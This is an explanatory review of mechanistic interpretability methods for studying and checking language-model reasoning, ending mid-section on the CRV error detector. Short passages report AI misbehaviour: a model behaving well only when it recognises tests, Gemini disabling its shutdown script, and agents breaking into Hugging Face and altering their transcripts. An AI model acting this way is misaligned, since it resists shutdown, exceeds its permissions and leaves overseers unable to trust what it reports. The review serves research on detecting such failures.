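# Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Improve Reasoning and Planning in Language Models and to Detect Their Failures

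## Reasoning, planning and the methods that look inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers form a hypothesis about what some part of the network does, then test it by intervening on that part. They have to work backwards because nobody writes the procedure by which a language model answers a question. Developers design a training process that sets billions of numerical weights, and the resulting model can do arithmetic or book a flight without anyone knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, counts knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding when it lets someone predict what the network will do or serves another practical end, such as controlling the network or designing a better one. Knowledge that helps improve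 a model's reasoning and planning, or catch errors in them, would meet that standard.

### Reasoning tasks and planning tasks

A reasoning task is one whose answer depends on intermediate results, such as a sum with carrying, a deduction from stated premises, or a question that joins two facts. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tests Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with public weights, on 400 questions of four types, which give a fair idea of the range. The model got 80 of 100 retrieval questions right, though these need only a single fact and hardly count as reasoning. It got 44 right on multi-hop questions, which need two facts (for example, what currency is used in the country where a celebrity was born). It got 73 on serial problems (chains of deduction, or keeping track of a changing situation) and 61 on puzzles about putting objects in order from clues.

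A planning task requires a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Typical examples are finding a path through a maze, turning one stack of blocks into another, calling software tools in a workable order, and navigating a website to complete a purchase. Planning is harder to check because an early action can look sensible and still put the goal out of reach. Planning overlaps with reasoning, since writing a long proof also takes planning. Even writing a line of verse that has to end on a rhyme takes a little.

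The methods can be compared on one short prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed them with "Austin". It may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin from a similar sentence in training. Both routes produce the same output, so the output alone can't show which one the model used.

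### How a transformer arrives at a word

Language models of this kind are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B, it has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers.

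Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the last word of the question. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons process the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

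Because layers only ever add to the stream, a logit is a sum of contributions. Leaving out constant terms, the score of a word $w$ is

$$\text{logit}(w)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,u_w\cdot\Big(e+\sum_{\ell,h}a_{\ell,h}+\sum_{\ell,i}n_{\ell,i}\,d_{\ell,i}\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds, $n_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $d_{\ell,i}$ is the direction in which that neuron writes, $u_w$ is the output vector for $w$, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector. Multiplying out the bracket gives each head and neuron its own share of the score for "Austin". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct logit attribution.

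The factor $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so the shares add up only if $\sigma$ is held fixed at its value for the given prompt. More seriously, the sum counts only direct contributions. A head that carries "Texas" to the end of the sentence may add nothing directly to the score of "Austin", but a later neuron may be able to add to that score only if "Texas" is there.

### Reading: the logit lens and the probe

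The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there. This produces a list of the words that score highest at that point. In early layers the list is often gibberish because the stream is not yet in the format the readout needs, so later variants convert the vector first. Zahedi and colleagues used one such variant, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which accounts for how a small change at a given layer affects the output on average.

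On the Dallas question in Gemma, the J-lens has "Texas" among its top five words at the last token from layer 23 and "Austin" from layer 26, as one would expect if the model takes two steps. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" enters the top five at layer 6. Over the 25 American questions that Gemma answered correctly, the J-lens found the state at the city token from a median of layer 7, while the plain logit lens found it only from layer 22.

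A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To detect "Texas", for example, they would run the model on many sentences about cities, record the vector $h$ at each city's name, and fit a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ so that $v\cdot h+b$ is high when the city is Texan and low otherwise. Unlike a lens, which can find only words, a probe can be trained to find any property labeled in the examples, including whether a step of a calculation is wrong, so it is the natural tool for detecting errors.

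A probe is only as good as its training examples, though. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, one concept may occupy several directions (cats in biology, cats as pets), and a probe trained on some contexts can miss the others. A deeper limit, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the field's open problems, is that probes detect correlations and do not identify causes. A highly accurate Texas probe proves that the information is in the vector, but not that any later layer uses it. The lens has the same limit, and greater accuracy does not remove it.

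### Testing: activation patching

To find out what the model uses, one has to change something and watch the answer. Activation patching does this with two runs. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, here the same question about Oakland, and stores its activations. Then the researcher runs the Dallas question, replaces one activation with the stored one from the same place, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento", the replaced activation matters. The usual measure is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

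$$\text{effect}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{Dallas}}}{P_{\text{Oakland}}-P_{\text{Dallas}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "Sacramento". Suppose it is 0.90 on the Oakland question, 0.01 on the Dallas question and 0.70 after the patch. The effect is then 0.69/0.89, or about 0.78. A value near 1 means that the patched activation is enough, on this prompt, to carry the difference between the two cities.

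Zahedi and colleagues did this layer by layer in Gemma. Copying the vector at the city's name changed the answer at any layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the vector at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25 on. So somewhere around layer 24, the answer stops depending on the vector at the city's name and starts depending on the one at the last token.

Patching provides causal evidence, but the evidence is coarse. A patch copies the whole vector, so it shows where the decisive information is but not which part of the vector carries it. A full sweep also takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first, then patch only the promising candidates.

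### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Breaking a vector into meaningful parts is hard because many individual neurons, the obvious units, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In this literature, a feature is a direction in the activations that represents one interpretable concept.

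A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a few active features out of a very large number, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$c=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,c+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so $c$ is a list of feature strengths with most entries at zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|c\|_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With an SAE, a researcher can list the concepts present in a vector without guessing them beforehand, which neither a probe nor a patch allows. The list doesn't show how the network computed those concepts or whether it later uses them.

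A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce the activation it receives. The transcoder is a sparse substitute for the layer, so its features represent steps of computation. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features, in which a feature can write to its own layer and every later one.

Researchers can use transcoders to draw an attribution graph, a map of how tokens and features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method. They run the model on the prompt, note which features are active, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they took. The influence of one feature on another is then the activation of the source feature times the weight that connects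 it to the target, $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$. Even a short prompt can yield millions of links. The researchers prune the weak ones, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and then group related features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group then activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model uses both the two-step path and the shortcut.

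The labels deserve some caution. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs (2026)*, in which language models write the descriptions, lists a "Texas (state)" feature and a "say capital city" feature for a nearly identical prompt. It also lists a feature for capital in the financial sense, which presumably contributes little to the answer, Austin.

Such a graph describes the substitute model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with transcoder features, the substitute produced the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they were ones on which the original was right but not very confident. For a single prompt, they make up the difference by adding error nodes, which feed into the graph but have no inputs or interpretation, so the outputs match exactly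 by construction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Freezing attention also leaves part of the computation out of the graph. When Claude picks option B because the Second World War ended in 1945, the graph traces "B" back to a feature for the correct answer but doesn't show how the model identified that answer as correct. The substitute model may also use different mechanisms from the original even when their outputs match. When the team disturbed both models in the same way, their responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged widely over further layers.

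Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, while modern models write reasoning that runs to thousands of words.

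### Steering, and what a changed answer proves

An attribution graph therefore provides hypotheses, which researchers test on the original model by steering, or changing activations while the model runs to alter its behavior. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it produced words that were not capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas version of the question and activated the "California" features taken from the Oakland version, and the model answered "Sacramento".

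Zahedi and colleagues made the same exchange in Gemma without any transcoder. Their edit removes from the vector $h$ its component along the old word's direction $d_o$ and adds $s$ times as much along the new word's direction $d_n$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d_o)\,d_o+s\,|h\cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

Editing the token "Dallas" in layer 21 with $s=4$ changed the model's answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Over 40 pairs of American cities, the edit produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, as often as copying the whole vector did, and random edits never produced it. At the last token, where a lens shows "Texas" just as clearly, the edit worked for at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". So "Texas" is readable at both tokens, but the model works out the capital only from the "Dallas" token. This is an unusually clear example of the gap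 between reading a correlation and showing a cause, though it comes from a single small model and only from questions the model got right.

Steering results can also mislead. In the same study, adding the output vector for a different capital at the last token made Gemma name that capital at least 90% of the time from layer 7 on. This reveals very little about how Gemma finds capitals, because the edit inserts the answer directly and bypasses whatever the model was computing. The state swap is better evidence because the researchers inserted California and the model had to produce "Sacramento" itself.

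Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found the two-step route when they traced the Dallas question in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary MLP neurons instead of an SAE or transcoder. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The result looks somewhat tidier than it is, because they picked the neurons by hand and chose a steering strength separately for each group. Still, it weakens the assumption that neurons are useless as units of analysis and that one must train a compute-intensive substitute before tracing anything.

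### One answer or a whole class of answers

The Dallas graph is a local explanation because it accounts for one output on one prompt. A global explanation has to hold over a whole class of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems.

Addition is an example of the global kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features that were active on at least ten of them, and examined the fixed weights between those features. Features that promote a number ending in 5 take input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" whatever the other digits are, so these connections are part of a general procedure. Outside such a narrow domain, the fixed weights are much harder to interpret because they also link features that are never active together,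 and those links don't affect what the model does.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers have two standard tests for checking a circuit across a class of inputs. In the first, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is different from the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning. In the second, they disable the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains without it. If the circuit is complete, almost none does. Arora and colleagues achieved nearly perfect results on both tests for subject-verb agreement with a circuit of about 200 neurons.

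A convincing explanation of one example may not hold for others. For cities outside the United States, Zahedi and colleagues found that the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks like a memorised shortcut. Yet swapping the country at the city token redirected the answer in 98% of pairs, which suggests that the model does use the country to find the capital. The Dallas explanation would have predicted only the second result. Gemma also got many of these questions wrong, including 21 of the 46 American ones. In most of its errors across both sets, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich. An explanation that covers only the correct answers would leave out these errors, which anyone trying to repair the model most needs to understand.

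### Why a good detector can still raise mostly false alarms

Much of the work on failures produces a detector that scores how likely each answer or reasoning step is to be wrong. The score may come from a probe or, as in circuit-based verification, from a classifier that uses properties of the attribution graph. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random non-error. For example, if two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a wrong step with a correct one. The wrong step scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though some papers multiply these values by 100.

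AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, and that is why it can mislead. Take a detector that catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If its scores follow ordinary bell curves, its AUROC is about 0.93, which most papers would report with some pride. Here is what it does with 1,000 steps:

| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
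|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

When errors are rare, six in seven alarms are false, even though the detector is unchanged. A stricter threshold that flags only 1% of correct steps reduces the false alarms in this case to about 10, but it also catches only 8 of the 20 errors. Either threshold may be acceptable if the system only sends flagged steps for a second look. Rewriting every flagged step is riskier, because at the looser threshold the system would alter 98 correct steps to reach 16 wrong ones.

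## Three views of what interpretability can do for reasoning

Daking Rai, Ziyu Yao and seven other researchers argued for joining these two subjects in their call for the *1st Workshop on the Application of LLM Explainability to Reasoning and Planning*, held at the language-model conference COLM in 2025. They wrote that developers had got models to reason and plan without knowing how the models did it or where they could fail. Explainability researchers, meanwhile, had worked mostly on simplified tasks, and hardly any of their findings applied directly to realistic reasoning or planning. They added that this mismatch had made people doubt whether explainability research has any practical meaning.

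The papers at the XLLM-Reason-Plan workshop suggest that the gap was wide. Only one of the 21 titles on the workshop's page mentions planning, and that paper is a large-scale evaluation of whether general-purpose models can plan. Another paper is about the mechanisms behind errors in balancing parentheses, a task very different from buying something on a website.

Researchers disagree about how to close the gap. Some think developers can learn what to repair by understanding a mechanism. Others would start from a practical problem and study the model's internals only as far as the problem requires. Sceptics think present explanations are too partial for real tasks, and put more trust in ordinary training and checks on what models do. Many people hold a mixture of these views.

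### Find the mechanism, then repair it

When Gemma is asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa and answers "Florida", a test records only that the answer is wrong. The model may never have retrieved "Tallahassee", or it may have retrieved it but produced a stronger signal for "Florida". Knowing which fault occurred would show which repair to try. More training on state capitals might fix the first, while the second calls for weakening whatever promotes the state's name.

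Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Ordinary evaluations detect failures without identifying their causes, and some failures, such as hallucination, persist as models grow. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may cause new problems, whereas changing only the responsible components could fix the flaw without affecting anything else. They concede that such repairs are not yet fully practical.

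Their main proposal is to judge the field by how actionable its findings are. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision serves a purpose outside interpretability research. How actionable a finding is depends on how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. A closing remark that some result could inform safety research rates poorly on both criteria. Methods for editing facts in a model's weights, which grew out of the idea that MLP layers work like a lookup table, rate well because they specify which weights to change and their inventors measured the effect of the change.

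Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that much of the field falls short of this standard. Many studies of mechanisms cover the prediction of a single token, while people use models to write long answers. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues therefore use a checklist to ask researchers to carry out the proposed action themselves, beat prompting and fine-tuning, repeat the result across settings and random seeds, and check that the model keeps its other abilities.

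Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, turn the idea into a procedure, with a collection of more than 200 papers that use parts of it. It begins by locating the components responsible for a behaviour, using gradients to choose which ones to patch. Let $F$ be an output score, such as the logit of the right answer, and let $o$ be the activation of one component. The estimated effect of replacing $o$ with some other value $\tilde{o}$ is

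$$\Delta F(o)\approx\nabla_o F\cdot(\tilde{o}-o)$$

One backward pass supplies the gradients for all components together.

Next comes the intervention. The cheapest kind multiplies the component's activation by a number $\alpha$ while the model runs: 0 removes it, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles it. Adding a steering vector is another option. For a permanent change, developers can retrain only the selected weights $w$ on examples of the behaviour they want and freeze the rest:

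$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\nabla_w L$$

where $L$ is the error on those examples and $\eta$ the size of the step. Zhang and colleagues list logic and reasoning among the abilities that such methods can improve.

They also argue that improvement from outside, through larger models and more data, is running into bottlenecks. That is hard to reconcile with how fast models improved in 2026. The case for repair doesn't depend on this claim, but it does require the located components to be better targets than components chosen some other way. If retraining a random selection of the same size works equally well, locating the components adds work without improving the result.

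Goodfire, an interpretability startup, would go further and use the methods during training. Its *Intentional Design* compares present training to an open-loop control system, which runs without correcting itself, like a heater on a timer. The company wants a closed loop, like a thermostat, in which developers see what a model is learning and adjust the training as it goes. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being possible.

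### Are the neurons already readable?

A repair of this kind needs parts that a person can understand, and the theory of superposition implies that single neurons are poor candidates. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped build the case for that theory, turned against it in his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced long passages of the essay on his blog, thezvi.

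The essay returns to a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had treated it as a plain case of arbitrary mixing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He argues that other neurons begin with one pattern and branch into related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

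In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he had interpreted only 1.7% of them in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain much of the difference, but a change in what counts as one meaning could.

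Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. A determined reader can find a theme in many odd lists. Dean Ball, in a sympathetic essay on his site Hyperdimensional, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until he explains that they all come from Italy. A better test is whether the description predicts how the neuron responds to inputs that nobody used in writing it.

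Nanda's other worry is that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can do something quite different in combination. This worry matters more for reasoning than his first, because a model could reach a wrong conclusion with every neuron doing its usual job. Cammarata answers that understanding builds up as in a crossword, where each solved word constrains the others. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuit for the Dallas question is a small example of how this might work.

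Some OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic event, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remained doubtful. Mowshowitz judged it solid but overstated in some ways, and pointed out that the field had not gone from 1.7% to 90% on the same measure. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper still to come. If he is right, developers could trace a faulty deduction through the model's own neurons without first training a substitute model, though they would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

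### Start from the problem and use the simplest method

Nanda's team had already dropped the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They advise researchers to start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They recommend trying simpler methods first, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering, and turning to more elaborate ones only when those fail.

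The advice comes from some disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a better score mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. The team reduced its work on SAEs but did not call them useless, because they remained good at finding things that nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or signs of implicit planning.

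When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Changing the model's internals thus revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary test had missed. A simple vector was enough to do this, and SAEs did not outperform it.

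In the other case, the researchers diagnosed an agent's bad decision without examining the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. From its chain of thought, Nanda and colleagues guessed that it was confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model complied every time. The team says openly that what it now proposes is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

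One reader replied that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want some researchers to keep following their curiosity. But they think researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and suggest stopping every two weeks or so to check whether the work is making progress.

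*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a sharper complaint. Interpretability requires the extra work of examining a model's internals but competes with methods that don't, so only the work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that understanding models will prove useful later, though a developer who wants fewer reasoning errors this year can reasonably ignore it.

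Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it also continues basic research on model cognition.

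Lindsey's reasons differ somewhat from DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues focus on what ambitious methods had failed to deliver. Lindsey is more concerned with what other methods may soon miss, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. After a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up disallowed actions, investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In this view, interpretability becomes more useful as external checks become less reliable, even if its own methods improve only slowly.

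### Train and test from the outside

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that anyone will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes him as saying in October 2024 that the obstacles are fundamental, though researchers may find some interesting clues. He would rather build AI that reaches its answers through a process people can break into interpretable parts.

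Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more scathing. Commenting on the DeepMind post, he called the field's disappointments entirely foreseeable and blamed them partly on a culture of genius worship. He said he had left interpretability out of his paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because he was sceptical of it.

Evidence for this view comes largely from people who would like interpretability to work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recounts that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature that had seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Attempts to use the maps, for instance to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods. He adds, though, that the field has begun to feel exciting again. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning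 often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) proposed measuring how incomplete an SAE's explanation is by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and testing how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. He estimated that with the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

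A seemingly small rise in prediction error can correspond to a loss that large because returns to compute diminish. If the part of the error that more training can remove shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is compute, then an SAE that raises this part by 41% cancels a tenfold increase in compute, and one that doubles it cancels a hundredfold increase. Nanda agreed with the basic point but thought the conversion to compute was hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful. The figures are two years old, but the part of the activations that SAEs miss could easily include whatever separates a correct deduction from a slightly wrong one.

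The alternative is to judge models by their behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to do this: fixed tests for known failures, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods check whether a model behaves as intended, but developers could check reasoning and planning in much the same way. OpenAI does not argue against looking inside models, and it admits that nobody can test every situation and that models may recognise a test. In one of its studies, models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still of some use for comparing them.

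Both sides can cite the events of July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This is a strong argument for checks from outside. But Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that the evaluator METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations at any stage, so we can't tell from this case whether doing so would have helped.

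### Where the views part

Much of this argument depends on things researchers can measure. For example, they can test whether a detector that reads activations catches reasoning errors that a simpler detector would miss. The simpler detector might use the model's confidence in its answer, or a second model that reads the written steps. If it does just as well, a developer has little reason to examine the model's internals, even if they are interesting.

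Locating a circuit before training helps only if training the located components improves the model more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and more than training an equally large set of components picked at random. Comparing the repaired model with the original is not enough, since almost any sensible training on the right examples will improve it.

Researchers might find that a model represents a later step in a plan in advance, and even show that this representation shapes the steps before it. That would be a real discovery about how models work, but sceptics would also want evidence that it helps people get better plans from them.

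It is also unclear whether results from short problems carry over to agents. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. A probe that finds the wrong line in a sum has only a few lines to search, but an agent that buys the wrong train ticket on its fortieth click may have misread the date on its third.

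## Can a model's internal computation show that a reasoning step is wrong?

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2026) have made the most direct attempt to detect reasoning errors from a model's internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* treats an attribution graph as a record of how the model produced one line of its reasoning, much as a programmer uses the trace of a crashed program. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), rests on the guess that the graphs of wrong lines differ systematically from those of right ones, and that a classifier could learn the difference.

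### How the method scores a step

CRV has four stages. First, the team replaces the MLP in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active at a time. All the later analysis uses this altered model.

Second, they draw an attribution graph for each step of the written reasoning. They start from the model's most probable next words after the step's last token and trace backwards to what influenced them. They then prune the graph to the parts that carry about 80% of the influence.

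The third stage reduces the graph to a fixed list of numbers, because two steps rarely activate the same features and a classifier needs comparable inputs. Some of the numbers describe the output, such as the probability of the top word. Others measure how many features are active, how strongly, and in which layers, but no number in the list represents what a feature means. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as its density (the share of possible links that exist) and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

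Finally, the team trains a gradient-boosting classifier on these lists. The classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by earlier trees. The total is a score for how likely the step is to be wrong.

Training it requires labelled steps from this particular model, which the team had to produce. They generated two synthetic sets of problems, one of arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers and one of Boolean expressions, which combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not". The third set was GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. A larger Llama model judged every step. For the two synthetic sets, a program also checked that the expression still had the right value after each step, and the team kept only the steps on which the program and the judge agreed. The GSM8K labels come from the Llama judge, with some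 manual review but no program check.

Even people find this labelling hard. Four of the researchers labelled about 700 of the synthetic steps, and agreed with each other on 87.3% and with the judge on 84.1%. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake, because a correct calculation that uses a wrong number is hard to call right or wrong. The team therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution.

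### What the scores mean in use

CRV beat every baseline on all three sets. The strongest baseline on arithmetic and GSM8K was Energy, a score computed from the size of all the logits. On Boolean expressions it was simply the probability of the model's top word. To see what CRV's results would mean for someone using it, suppose they set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of errors, and run it on 10,000 steps with the same error rate as the test data:

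| Steps | AUROC of CRV | AUROC of best baseline | Wrong steps in 10,000 | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 | 120 | 114 | about 3,660 |
| Boolean | 75.87 | 58.81 | 20 | 19 | about 7,900 |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 62.55 | 660 | 627 | about 7,440 |

CRV's false alarms reflect its false-positive rates of 37.09%, 79.17% and 79.61%. The best baselines did worse, at 63.33%, 88.42% and 86.34%, but CRV's rates are still too high for this use. On arithmetic, a person who checked every alarm would find a real error about once in 33 checks, compared with once in 83 by checking steps at random. On GSM8K, they would find one about once in 13 checks instead of once in 15, an improvement that hardly justifies drawing the graphs.

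Catching 95% of errors is a demanding target, and CRV looks better when it flags only the most suspicious steps. A measure called AUPR averages the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong over all levels of detection. On arithmetic, AUPR is 28.92% for CRV, 5.59% for the best baseline and 1.2% for guessing. Replacing CRV's classifier with a random forest, using the same graph statistics, gave 43.68%. CRV could therefore produce a short list of suspicious arithmetic steps that is worth reading. On GSM8K, its AUPR is only 14.3%, against 10.8% for the best baseline. The Boolean results are less certain because the test set, a fifth of the data, contains only about 50 wrong steps.

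Despite the method's name, the statistics on the graph's shape mattered least for detecting errors. Leaving them out lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 92.47 to 90.89, while leaving out the statistics on feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.31. Leaving out the overall statistics, which include the top word's probability and other measures available without examining the model's internals, lowered it to 89.62.

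In another check, the team built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. CRV still scored 85.95 on arithmetic and 70.32 on GSM8K, where the score was slightly higher than with the completed step. There is no mistake to detect at that point, but the model may already be heading for one, or the classifier may have learned which steps are hard. Both are useful to know, but the second is closer to predicting an error than to detecting one. On arithmetic, using the completed step raises the score by about six and a half points, so some of the signal there probably comes from the faulty computation itself.

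### Different tasks, different signatures

If wrong reasoning had a common signature inside the model, a classifier trained on one kind of error should recognise others. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training on each set and testing on the other two. These are the AUROCs:

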